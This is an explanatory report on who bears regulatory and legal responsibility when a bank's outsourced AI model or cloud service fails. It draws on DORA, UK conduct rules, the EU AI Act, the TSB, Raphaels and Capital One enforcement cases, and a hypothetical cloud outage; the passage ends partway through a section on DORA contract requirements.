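# Who is blamed when a bank's AI model fails: operational resilience law, conduct rules and AI law

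## The three parties, the three bodies of law and the kinds of blame

Banks in Europe increasingly run parts of their business on foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, that other companies build services on. A bank usually pays to use a model that another company trained, and the model usually runs in a third company's data centres. When the service stops or causes a customer to lose money, the fault may lie with any of the three companies or in how their services work together.

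European law has no single rule on who takes the blame when a bank's AI model fails. Three bodies of law may apply, and legislators and regulators wrote them at different times for different purposes. Resilience law covers technology failures at financial firms, conduct rules cover how those firms treat their customers, and AI law covers the dangers of AI in any industry.

### A bank, a developer and a cloud provider

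The same three companies appear in every hypothetical case. The bank has its head office in an EU country, lends to households and takes their deposits, and owns a UK subsidiary with its own licence, directors and customers. The developer trains a foundation model and sells access to it through an interface, which lets the bank's software send text to the model over the internet and receive an answer. The bank never holds a copy of the model and cannot look inside it, and the developer decides when to replace it with a new version. The cloud provider rents out the computers that run both the model and the bank's own application, which is the software that staff and customers use.

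The bank has a contract with the developer and another with the cloud provider. The developer has its own contract with the cloud provider, which the bank has probably never read. The customer has a contract only with the bank and usually hasn't heard of the other two companies. A failure chain is the sequence from a first fault at one company to the harm to the bank's customers or the financial system, and it can run across all of these contracts.

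### What each body of law protects

Resilience law is meant to keep banking services running when technology breaks, so that people can still pay, borrow and get at their savings, and to stop one supplier's failure from taking down several banks at once. The main EU law is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and requires banks to manage technology risks from their suppliers as well as their own. In the UK, a firm has to set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the longest disruption it may allow. Most of these duties fall on the financial firm, but the EU and the UK have each added direct oversight of a limited set of suppliers. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) lists the four that the UK Treasury has designated (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and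 Oracle) and notes that banks still have to do their own due diligence and contingency planning. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged in November that advances in AI were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to stability, and were tying financial firms more closely together through common technologies and providers (*Financial Stability Report*, 2026).

Conduct rules protect customers from unfair treatment. A bank can break them even when its computers work perfectly, for example by selling someone the wrong loan. In the UK the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforces the Consumer Duty, under which firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Senior Managers regime makes named executives personally answerable for areas of a firm's business. The EU's conduct duties are spread across separate laws on consumer credit, payments and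 investments. These rules apply to firms that do regulated financial business and to the people who run them. *FCA warning on agentic AI* (Professional Adviser, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCA reminded firms using AI agents (software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions) that the obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA also addressed its guidance to technology companies, because a company whose agent moves money or arranges borrowing may itself need authorisation. A developer that only sells a bank access to a model probably doesn't need it.

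AI law protects safety and fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. For these parties, it mainly means the EU AI Act, which assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in its work. The developer is the provider of the foundation model, and the bank is usually a deployer, although a bank that puts a system into service under its own name can also be a provider. How strict the duties are depends heavily on the use. For example, a system that scores people's creditworthiness is high-risk, but one that drafts internal memos is not. The AI Act applies to the developer because it put a model on the market, whereas resilience law and conduct rules apply to a company because of its place in the financial system.

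A single fault can therefore be a failure under one body of law but not another. Suppose the bank uses the model to summarise complaint letters, and the developer lowers the amount of text that its interface accepts at one time. The bank's application then cuts the end off long letters without showing an error message. For three weeks, staff answer these complaints without knowing what the missing text said, and customers who used that part of the letter to ask for a pause in their repayments get no reply to the request. This is clearly a failure under the conduct rules. Under resilience law it is at best arguable, because the service kept running and a supervisor would have to count the lost text as a disruption. The AI Act's strict controls do not apply, because summarising complaints is not on its list of high-risk uses. Now suppose instead that the cloud provider loses a data centre for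 a day, and the bank processes the letters the next morning. Resilience supervisors may well want an explanation, but hardly any customers are worse off and AI law is not involved.

### Five meanings of blame

"Who is to blame?" can mean at least five different things here, and the answers need not name the same company.

If a regulator investigates a firm and finds that it broke a rule, it can punish the firm with a fine or an order, for instance to stop offering a service. The fine normally goes to public funds, so the customers with the unanswered letters receive none of it.

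A regulator can also fine an executive or ban that person from the industry. To do so, it must identify someone who was responsible for the area where the failure occurred and who fell short in running it, which can be hard with AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 84% of firms using AI had one or more people accountable for their overall AI framework. For particular uses of AI and their outputs, however, 72% of firms held executive leadership accountable, 64% the data science teams and the people who had built the system, and 57% the business areas that used it. Most firms reported three or more accountable persons or bodies. An investigator would have to start from these internal arrangements, although they do not settle anyone's legal position.

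Supervisory correction requires no finding that anyone broke a rule, and it often stays private. A supervisor who dislikes the way a bank handles its AI can tell it to fix the problem, pay for an outside review or delay a launch. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports a warning from lawyers that the FCA will use both supervision and enforcement against AI failings it has detected at more than 200 financial companies. Even failings at that many firms could lead only to private letters and no fines.

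Customers want their money back. Compensation depends on a loss, and a customer can seek it from the bank directly, through an ombudsman or in court. A customer may win compensation for one wrong answer that no regulator would investigate. However, a serious breach of resilience rules may leave nobody with a loss to claim for.

Once the bank has paid any fine and compensated its customers, it may try to recover the money from the developer or the cloud provider under their contract. No regulator takes part in this. How much the bank recovers depends on what the supplier promised and on the contract's cap on the supplier's liability, so the bank can recover nothing even when the fault began in another company's software. The law firm Burges Salmon, describing a global survey, reports significant and unresolved friction between financial firms and their vendors over accountability, even though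 the regulatory standard puts accountability and liability squarely on the firms.

### Gaps and double coverage

A gap is a point in a failure chain where no regime places an enforceable duty on the party best able to prevent the fault. There can be a gap even when somebody pays. For example, if only the developer could have warned of the new text limit and no regime required it to, the gap remains even if the FCA fines the bank, because the bank could not have prevented the fault. A promise in the developer's contract with the bank does not close the gap either, because only the bank can enforce it, and the bank may have agreed to a low cap on damages.

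Double coverage occurs when two or more regimes place a duty on the same party for the same failure, as when a bank has to answer for one wrong refusal of credit under both conduct rules and the AI Act. If the bank answers under conduct rules and the developer under the AI Act, there is no double coverage, because the duties fall on different companies. Double coverage is not always a defect in the law, because a bank can sometimes meet both duties with the same work at little extra cost. It causes trouble when the bank must file two reports on two deadlines or pay two fines.

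People can disagree about which party is "best able to prevent" a failure. In the case of the letters, the developer could have announced the new limit, but the bank could also have written its application, at little expense, to raise an alarm whenever it cut off text. Someone who believes that banks can test and monitor rented models well will find few gaps, because a duty on the bank then falls on the right party. The gaps will seem more numerous to anyone who thinks banks mostly take their suppliers' word that the models work.

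### How much banks know about the AI they buy

The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed UK financial firms about AI and machine learning since 2019, and the results are some of the best public evidence on this point. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports the fourth survey. Firms took part voluntarily (Burges Salmon, 2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed the full version, which had detailed questions on AI agents. The 2024 survey drew 118 responses, including 50 from UK banks, 19 from insurers and 18 from international banks.

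The figures below for 2026 come from DIGIT and Wraight, and most of the earlier ones from the Bank of England's 2024 report.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | no figure | 35% | 53% |
| Share of all systems rated high materiality | no figure | 16% | 7% |

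Materiality is a firm's own rating of how much depends on a system. In the 2024 survey the rating could take in the money exposed, the number of customers affected, the system's importance to business decisions and its possible effect on the firm's solvency. That year third-party systems made up about a third of all AI systems and about a third of the high-materiality ones, so firms seem to have been roughly as ready to buy an important system as an unimportant one. By 2026 they were buying a larger share of their important systems than of the rest. The 2026 figures imply that 9 or 10% of third-party systems were high-materiality, against 5 or 6% of in-house ones. The high-materiality share of all systems fell from 16% to 7%, but Wraight notes that the absolute number of these systems rose, so firms were adding minor systems faster still.

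Firms' knowledge of third-party AI has not kept up with their purchases of it. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed internally, and 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements for what they had bought. Applying model risk management to vendor-supplied models was difficult for 54%. Model risk management is the established process of checking that a model works and continues to work, which is hard when a bank cannot examine the model's inner workings. Another 49% had difficulty overseeing systems that third parties supplied or materially influenced, and 34% called limited transparency a major constraint on using third-party AI. Firms already reported gaps in their understanding in 2024, when 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used and 34% claimed complete understanding.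 The regulators attributed this largely to third-party models.

Firms also tend to buy from the same few suppliers. The three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported in 2026. In 2024 the three most-used model suppliers accounted for 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, has warned that where thousands of firms share the same providers "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system". Respondents seem to agree, as 40% rated critical third-party dependencies a high or severe concern now and 63% expected to within one to three years.

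So far banks have kept the riskiest tasks away from AI agents. DIGIT reports that 80% of the firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, but mostly to support human decisions. Some 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 2% had broadly autonomous ones. Only 16% used agents for automated communication with customers, though planned deployments would take that to 34%. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

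The survey is good evidence about dependence but weaker evidence about nearly every other aspect of control. The 24% figure deserves some trust because a firm has little reason to understate its own knowledge to its regulator. If anything, the true share is lower. The firms that volunteered may also be more interested in AI than the rest. The regulators cautioned that changes in the respondents and the survey's scope limit comparison between years, so the rise from 35% to 53% may partly reflect a change in who answered.

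The percentages also have different bases, since the 24% is a share of firms and the 53% is a share of systems. A small building society therefore counts as much as a global bank in the 24%. Almost half of the firms reported ten or fewer systems, while the ten firms with the most accounted for 43% of all systems, so the 53% may largely describe a few big institutions. The 53% also covers all kinds of bought-in AI, so it does not measure the share of important systems that run on foundation models.

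Understanding a model is different from controlling it. A bank may have little idea how a model works and still control what it does to customers, by testing every answer against a fixed set of cases, keeping staff ready to take over and being able to switch the model off. Another bank may understand a model thoroughly but have no say over when the developer changes it. The survey's governance figures are more useful here than its figures on knowledge. Monitoring would have caught the half-read letters, but only around half of the firms that completed the full survey reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems, although 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards.

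For the 81% that rely on vendor assurance and contracts, control depends on the contract terms, such as whether the developer must announce changes or let the bank audit its work. The figure does not cover those terms, and what firms have told regulators about negotiating them is not encouraging. At AI roundtables held by the Bank of England (2026), participants described contract talks with AI suppliers as slow because suppliers varied in how well they knew regulated firms' compliance requirements. Some thought the market would eventually produce minimum standards, at a cost in the meantime, and several suggested that the Bank could bring financial and technology firms together to agree on them. Some also said that changing suppliers may become harder as banks build models into agents throughout their core business, which would weaken a bank's threat to switch.

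## Past outsourcing failures: TSB, Raphaels and Capital One

Banks depended on other companies' technology long before they rented foundation models, and regulators have already had to decide who is responsible when that technology fails. They published detailed reasons for their decisions on TSB and Raphaels, two UK banks whose services stopped, and on Capital One, an American bank that lost control of customer data it kept on Amazon's cloud. In all three cases, a supplier was closely involved and the regulators punished the bank.

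### TSB's move to a new platform

TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems under a contract that could have run until 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid in 2015 and expected to save money by moving TSB to a version of its own banking platform. Two Sabadell technology companies, trading as SABIS, built the new platform and had a contract to run it, so TSB's suppliers were also its sister companies.

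TSB moved most of its operations off Lloyds' systems over one weekend, from 20 to 22 April 2018. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, later investigated. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2022), the data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did branch technology, and some card payments did not go through. The problems affected all 550 branches. TSB could not return to Lloyds' systems because the move was practically irreversible. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, the failures affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took nearly eight months to resolve them all.

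The direct causes were faults in configuration, capacity and coding. The PRA concentrated on why TSB had not found them earlier. The new platform ran in two data centres at once, so that one could keep running if the other failed. TSB had planned to test the platform's performance across both, but in the weeks before the move SABIS proposed testing in only one. TSB's technology staff agreed informally, kept no record of the decision and did not tell the committees that were supposed to make it, because they did not think it created a risk. After the move, errors in the two-centre configuration broke customers' sessions on the app and the website. Testing both centres might have revealed some of these errors.

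TSB also knew too little about the companies behind SABIS. The contracts provided for 85 subcontractors, 11 of which supplied critical or important services, and TSB had no contracts of its own with them for this work. SABIS had never managed subcontractors in the UK. In October 2017 a monthly risk report warned TSB's board that the bank still could not understand its full exposure. Four months later SABIS had not finished its own system for managing suppliers. TSB had moved a few services early, including cash machines and the mobile app. These had already suffered failures, but the bank did not formally reassess whether SABIS could handle the rest. None of the 22 risks TSB listed for the programme explicitly covered SABIS failing to deliver.

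The two UK regulators fined TSB separately in December 2022, and neither fined SABIS. The Bank of England reported fines of £29.75 million from the FCA and £18.9 million from the PRA, each after a 30% discount for settling. The FCA's list of *2022 fines* (2022) refers to the duty to take reasonable care in organising and controlling the bank's affairs. The PRA relied on its own rules, which require a bank to act with due skill, care and diligence and to organise its affairs responsibly. These duties overlap heavily, so TSB is an early example of double coverage, although the FCA was acting for customers and the PRA for the stability of the bank. Mortgage Solutions' *TSB hit with £48m fine over operational failings* (2022) reports that TSB also paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

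### Carlos Abarca and the reasonable-steps test

In April 2023 the PRA also fined Abarca. Under the Senior Managers regime, senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the part of the business they run complies with the regulators' requirements. To fine a senior manager, the regulator must therefore show that the manager was responsible for the area, that the firm broke a requirement there, and that the manager did less than a reasonable person in the same job would have done.

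Abarca's responsibility was easy to establish because TSB had put him in charge of its technology and its relationship with SABIS, including that relationship's compliance with the PRA's outsourcing rules. The PRA had already found that TSB managed the outsourcing badly. The remaining question was what Abarca had done about it, and much of the answer depended on one letter.

On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to Abarca that the platform was nearly ready. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS felt "comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". SABIS added that three of the four subcontractors it considered critical had confirmed they were ready, and that it expected the fourth to do so. All but one of these confirmations listed tests or tasks still to complete. The PRA described the assurances as, to some extent, "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation". SABIS completed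 the outstanding tests on 17 April, but Abarca did not ask for an updated letter or further formal confirmation from the subcontractors. The same day, he attested that the board could rely on what SABIS had told him. The board did not receive the letter. It received a 972-page memorandum with one paragraph from Abarca on SABIS's readiness.

The PRA's criticisms make it fairly clear what reasonable steps would have been. Abarca should have made sure that TSB reassessed SABIS after the early failures, obtained facts about completed tests instead of forecasts, and found out whether SABIS had questioned its subcontractors' confirmations or just passed them on. The subcontractors' contracts complied with the outsourcing rules, but the PRA held that Abarca could not rely on that, because a bank must also check what its suppliers actually do.

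The PRA concluded that his conduct "fell outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position. Because the test allows a range of reasonable responses, an executive whose decision turns out badly can still pass it if a careful person could have made the same decision with the same information. The PRA also expected more care than it would for routine work, because the move was large, complex and risky.

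The Prudential Regulation Authority did not find that Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, had been dishonest or reckless. It set his fine at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, which came to £116,600, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled. Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB, so he presumably knew the supplier better than almost anyone else at the bank, but he still needed evidence that the platform worked. People disagree about how the same test applies to executives who approve AI agents.

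### Raphaels and a failure two companies away

SABIS had a contract to build and run TSB's platform, but the fault at Raphaels, a UK bank, began at a company with which the bank had only a limited agreement. Raphaels issued prepaid cards and had about 5.3 million in use by 2016. It hired companies called programme managers to run the card schemes, and they hired a card processor, whose computers approved or declined each payment. Raphaels had to approve the choice of processor. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2019), Raphaels' own agreement with the processor mainly allowed the bank to take control of a scheme if the programme manager stopped responding.

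The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2019) explains the outage in unusual detail. At 4:22 in the morning on Christmas Eve 2015, two of the processor's seven database systems malfunctioned, and payment approvals for three of Raphaels' card schemes depended on those two. The processor had a backup data centre, but its recovery plan assumed that all seven systems would fail together, so its staff could not switch to the backup while five were still running. They built a standby system by hand, which took more than seven hours. The malfunction also disabled the processor's automatic alert to clients. Raphaels heard about the problem at nine o'clock, from two of the programme managers.

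During the outage, 3,367 customers could not use their cards, and the processor declined 5,356 payments worth £558,400. The worst-affected scheme paid weekly wages to seasonal workers, some of whom complained that they could not withdraw money or pay bills.

The FCA blamed Raphaels for not knowing about the faulty recovery plan, although nobody at the bank had written it or caused the malfunction. Raphaels' contracts with the programme managers required that the processor's systems have no single point of failure, that the backup site be tested every year, and that services recover within four hours. The bank had no adequate way of checking whether these requirements were met. Its questionnaire about emergency plans had no questions about subcontractors, and none of the three affected programme managers had filled it in.

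Raphaels had also missed warnings. In April 2014 an outage at the same processor had affected 57 customers, and the bank appears not to have looked for the underlying cause. Someone at the bank reviewed the processor's emergency plan that year and noticed that it did not apply to a "day to day system failure", but the FCA found no evidence that anyone followed this up.

The FCA fined Raphaels £775,100 and the PRA fined it £1,121,512, both after a discount for settling. The PRA treated the case as particularly serious because it had taken action against Raphaels over its outsourcing six weeks before the outage. Both fines rested on the principle, stated by the FCA, that a firm that outsources work remains fully accountable for its regulatory obligations and cannot delegate them. Mark Steward, then the FCA's head of enforcement, said "There is no lower standard for outsourced systems" in a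 statement that appears in BCI's *FCA and PRA jointly fine Raphaels Bank £1.89m* (2019).

The processor was the company best able to prevent the long outage, since it wrote the recovery plan and knew how its databases worked. The regulators' decisions mention only its contractual obligations. If those were its only obligations, there was a gap in accountability, even though two regulators fined the bank. That gap did little to undermine the case for fining Raphaels, because the bank could have discovered the weakness by asking what would happen if some of the databases failed, and the 2014 outage had given it a good reason to ask.

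### Capital One and the division of security in the cloud

Cloud companies usually divide security work with their customers in advance. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, calls its version the shared responsibility model. Amazon protects the buildings, the machines and the software that runs the cloud, while the customer protects what it puts in the cloud, for example by deciding who can read its data and setting up its firewalls correctly. The boundary depends on the service. A customer that rents a bare virtual server has to keep the operating system up to date, but Amazon does this for a customer that rents a ready-made database.

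In 2019 an intruder copied personal data from Capital One by exploiting a mistake in how the bank had set up its part of Amazon's cloud. The breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, according to ORX News. Under Amazon's model for dividing responsibility with its customers, Capital One was responsible for the mistake.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) looks well beyond the mistake that let the intruder in and traces the problem back to around 2015, when the bank failed to assess the risks properly before moving its technology to the cloud. The OCC found weaknesses in network security, controls against data loss and the handling of alerts. The bank's internal auditors missed many of these weaknesses.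 When they did raise concerns, the board did not take effective action to hold managers to account. Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The order does not name Amazon. The OCC did not need to decide whether Amazon had met its obligations to the bank, because the bank had to manage its risks whatever the two companies had agreed. The OCC (2020) gave the bank some credit for notifying customers and putting matters right, and sent the penalty to the US Treasury. The Federal Reserve separately ordered the bank's parent company to improve its risk management (regreport.info, *Capital One hit with $80 million civil money penalty over 2019 data breach*, 2020). According to Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020), this was the OCC's first significant penalty against a bank over a data breach.

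Customers sued both Capital One and Amazon in a federal court in Virginia, and in 2020 the judge allowed part of the case against each to continue. Capital One then agreed to a $190 million settlement that also ended the claims against Amazon. The court approved the settlement in 2022, and no court ever decided whether Amazon shared the blame.

That question was worth deciding, because a cloud provider can choose default settings that make mistakes less likely or less damaging for all its customers at once, while a bank can correct only its own settings. The shared responsibility model is a sensible way to allocate tasks, but Amazon wrote it, so it is weak evidence of who could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

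### What US regulators now expect of banks

The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued joint guidance on suppliers in June 2023. It covers planning, the first checks on a supplier, the contract, monitoring and the end of the arrangement. Under the guidance, a bank remains responsible for work it outsources, which is also the British position.

The guidance may soon change. The three agencies and the regulator of credit unions proposed a new version on 11 September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). The proposal is not final, and two months later they gave the public more time to respond, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). Banks have also been pressing for changes. The Consumer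 Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) contains joint recommendations from four industry groups on the future of these rules.

From 2011 the main American guidance on models was SR 11-7, which told banks to test and monitor the quantitative models they used in decisions. The agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new guidance still discusses models bought from suppliers, but excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is not enforceable, and the OCC will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The agencies plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including the kinds they left out.

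American banks therefore have no model-risk guidance written for services built on foundation models. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, an article from the trade publication Risk.net, reports that even under the old guidance, most banks skipped validation of Microsoft Copilot and similar tools by classing them as productivity software.

Such a bank still has duties. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* notes that supervisors can object when poor risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or to another breach of the law. The OCC fined Capital One partly for "unsafe or unsound practices", a phrase broad enough to cover a badly managed AI model. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has said that she expects banks' other risk-management practices to cover generative AI and agents, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword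 To Banks*. Examiners have also begun to ask about AI during routine visits, as PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some of the tools they need. Harker may well be right about examiners' powers, but a bank would still find it hard to know in advance what they will consider adequate.

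The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 also lets US banking regulators directly examine certain services that another company performs for a bank, as if the bank were doing the work on its own premises. The Act lists jobs such as sorting cheques and calculating interest, along with other "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". Using a foundation model to summarise complaints or help assess borrowers might count as a similar function, but Congress did not have anything like it in mind. The regulator of credit unions, however, cannot examine their suppliers, a weakness that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, raised in May 2025, according to State of AI.

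The power to examine a supplier does not reduce the bank's responsibility. An examiner who finds a weakness at a cloud company can press that company to fix it, but a bank that missed the same weakness is still responsible for its own checks.

### Should responsibility stay with the bank?

The best argument for the rule is that it stops banks from escaping regulation by outsourcing. If a bank could pass its duties to a supplier along with the work, it would have a reason to choose a cheap supplier that regulators could not reach. Making the bank answerable also gives customers and regulators one company to approach first. Without the rule, Raphaels could have blamed the programme managers, who would have blamed the processor, and seasonal workers without their wages would have had to find out which of several unfamiliar companies was responsible.

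It also puts the duty on the company that knows how the technology is used. The processor could see that payments were failing, but Raphaels was better placed to know that some of the cards carried people's wages and that the service had to be restored within four hours. Similarly, the developer of a foundation model usually doesn't know that a particular request concerns a customer who is behind on a mortgage, but the bank can decide that such requests must always go to a person.

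The rule should also make banks choose and check their suppliers more carefully, although it is hard to say how much more. The PRA had already acted against Raphaels over outsourcing, but too late to prevent the 2015 outage, and the bank's arrangements remained inadequate for another year afterwards. This is only one small bank, but its case suggests that a penalty does not quickly produce good supervision of suppliers.

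The main objection is that a bank may be unable to inspect or change the thing that fails. Regulators partly accept this. Many smaller banks rely on core providers, companies that keep their basic account records. In September 2026 the US agencies said that these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt their checks (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). Raphaels noted in its own emergency plan that some suppliers would refuse to complete its questionnaire. A large bank can threaten to take its business elsewhere, but a small one that needs a core provider may have to accept whatever the provider tells it.

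Fining a bank does not do much to prevent the next failure when the bank has so little influence over its supplier. The fine affects the supplier only if the bank can recover the money under its contract or moves its business elsewhere. Advising banks to choose a better supplier does not help much either if they all buy from the same few companies.

The TSB, Raphaels and Capital One cases support this objection less than one might expect. Regulators did not fine these banks simply because a supplier had failed, and all three could have done better with information or powers they already had. TSB accepted forecasts when it needed test results, Raphaels ignored an earlier outage at the same processor, and Capital One controlled the settings that the intruder exploited.

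These three cases were also likely to show a bank at fault, because regulators publish final notices when they have established a breach. If a bank checks its supplier thoroughly and the supplier fails anyway, there may be no breach and so no notice. The cases therefore cannot show how often banks suffer failures they had no reasonable way to prevent.

In such a case, the rule might lead to no punishment. The UK outsourcing rule that applied to Raphaels required reasonable steps to avoid undue additional risk, so a bank that had taken those steps could defend itself. If the supplier had no regulatory duty, regulators might then be unable to penalise either firm, even if the bank compensated its customers. The principle that responsibility stays with the bank is a convincing reason to keep the bank's duties in place, but a poor reason to exempt everyone else.

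### How a foundation model differs from a payment platform

The hard case, in which a careful bank suffers a failure it could not prevent, is likely to be more common with foundation models. A payment platform should approve a payment when a customer with enough money presents a valid card, so a tester can check thousands of examples against the correct result. A model that answers customers' questions has no complete list of correct answers. It can also respond differently to two wordings of the same question, so a bank can test a sample and still miss the wording that causes a failure.

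The bank also has less chance of understanding why the model fails. An engineer could have drawn a diagram of the card processor's seven databases and shown that Raphaels depended on two of them. No comparable diagram can show why a foundation model gives a particular answer, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that the developer adjusted during training. Even the developer often cannot trace an error to its cause. The FCA could fairly criticise Raphaels for failing to ask a question that the processor could have answered, but it would be harder to criticise a bank for failing to obtain an explanation that the developer cannot give.

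TSB also had more control over the timing of changes than a bank using a foundation model has. It decided when to move to its new platform and could have waited, since its contract with Lloyds had years to run. The developer of a foundation model decides when to replace it, and a bank may be able to stay on the old version for some months but not indefinitely. SABIS was also building a platform for TSB, and the PRA accepted that the two companies' commercial interests were substantially aligned. A developer with many thousands of customers may give little weight to one bank's need for stability.

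AI also makes it harder to draw the boundary in the shared responsibility model. An investigator can usually tell whose firewall was set wrongly. But an AI model's bad advice to a customer may result from a combination of the developer's training, the bank's written instructions and the documents the bank supplied, each of which might have been harmless without the others.

TSB could not go back to its old platform once it had moved its customers' accounts, but a bank that has kept enough trained staff can switch off a foundation model within minutes and return to manual work. It is therefore reasonable to expect banks to limit the damage from a bad model, even when they could not have predicted the fault.

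None of this excuses a bank that neglects the ordinary computing a model depends on. A foundation model runs in data centres that can lose power or capacity. Its developer can tell the bank where they are, which ones take over in an emergency and when someone last tested the switchover. A bank can ask for those test results today, much as Raphaels could have asked about the processor's databases in 2014.

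## A cloud outage stops the bank's AI service

A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area that a cloud provider runs as a unit. Suppose the developer serves its European customers from a single region, which fails at 8 a.m. on a Friday and stays down for nine hours. The servers that hold the bank's accounts keep working. The bank's AI application also keeps running, because it is hosted in another region of the same cloud, but every request it sends to the model returns an error.

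The outage stops two services. The first is the model that reviews suspicious payments. It normally reads each payment flagged by the bank's older fraud software alongside the customer's recent history, then releases it or passes it to an investigator. The older software still works, but the payments it flags now wait. The second is the chat assistant that handles most customer questions, so people who want to know where their money is have to phone the bank.

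The bank could release the payments without the second check, which would let wages and rent go out but also let some fraud through. It decides to hold them, and its staff check as many as they can by hand.

### Is access to a model an ICT service?

DORA's rules on suppliers apply to the developer only if it provides an "ICT service", where ICT stands for information and communication technology. DORA, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), defines ICT services as digital and data services provided through ICT systems to one or more users "on an ongoing basis". Access to a foundation model easily fits this definition because the bank sends text to the developer's computers and receives answers all day. The definition does not depend on how those computers produce the answers.

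The answer might differ if the bank downloaded an open-weight model, whose files the developer publishes for others to run. The developer would then have supplied a product once rather than a continuing service, and the model would probably count as part of the bank's own systems. If the bank ran it on rented computers, the company renting them out would be the ICT supplier.

DORA's requirements are stricter when a service supports a "critical or important function", such as one whose disruption would materially impair the continuity of the bank's services or its compliance with financial law. Fraud screening very likely qualifies, because payments stop without it. Banks in the euro area also have to deliver instant payments within ten seconds, which is too little time for a person to check them. It is less clear whether the chat assistant qualifies, since a bank with plenty of telephone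 staff could reasonably treat it as a convenience. If the bank buys the model for both uses under one contract, that contract has to meet the stricter standard even if the chat assistant alone would not require it.

### What DORA requires before the outage

Article 5 of DORA gives the bank's management body, usually its board of directors, "ultimate responsibility" for technology risk. The board has to approve the plans for continuity and recovery, review the policy on suppliers, and make sure it hears about supplier contracts and planned changes to them. Directors must keep their own knowledge current, so they cannot excuse themselves by saying that AI is too technical. They should have approved a plan for losing access to the model, though they needn't know which region it runs in. DORA also lets national authorities penalise individual directors, under conditions each country sets.

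Other articles set out what the plan must cover. The bank must record which processes depend on suppliers (Article 8) and look for single points of failure (Article 10). It must have continuity plans, especially for critical functions it has outsourced, and test those plans at least once a year (Article 11). It must also keep enough backup capacity for its needs and set a recovery time for each function (Article 12). Every year, it must test each system that supports a critical function (Article 24).

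The bank could run a simple test by blocking its application from reaching the model for a few hours and counting how many payments its staff managed to check. A bank that had practised only for the loss of its own data centre could pass every test and still be unprepared for this outage, much as the card processor in the Raphaels case had a recovery plan for a different kind of failure from the one it suffered.

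DORA leaves the choice of backup to the bank, and every choice has a drawback. A model from a second developer would keep the service running, but it may give a different result for the same payment, so the bank would have to test it as thoroughly as the first. A small model on the bank's own servers would be less capable. Staff can use their judgment, but they work slowly and are expensive to keep in reserve. DORA also sets no maximum length for an outage, so a supervisor would mostly ask whether the bank's recovery time was sensible and its preparations adequate.

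Like the principle that the FCA applied to Raphaels, Article 28 of the EU's DORA keeps a bank that uses ICT suppliers "fully responsible" for its obligations under DORA and financial law. Most of these obligations are to plan, test and recover, so a bank that did all this well may have broken no rule, even though its customers waited nine hours.

### The contract with the developer and the contract behind it

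Article 30 of DORA sets out what the bank's contract with the developer must contain. Every ICT contract must state the regions or countries where the supplier provides the service, describe the service levels, and oblige the supplier to help during an incident, free or at a price fixed in advance. For a critical function, the contract must also set precise performance targets, require the supplier to keep tested contingency plans and to warn the bank of anything that might materially affect the service, and let the bank inspect and audit the supplier.

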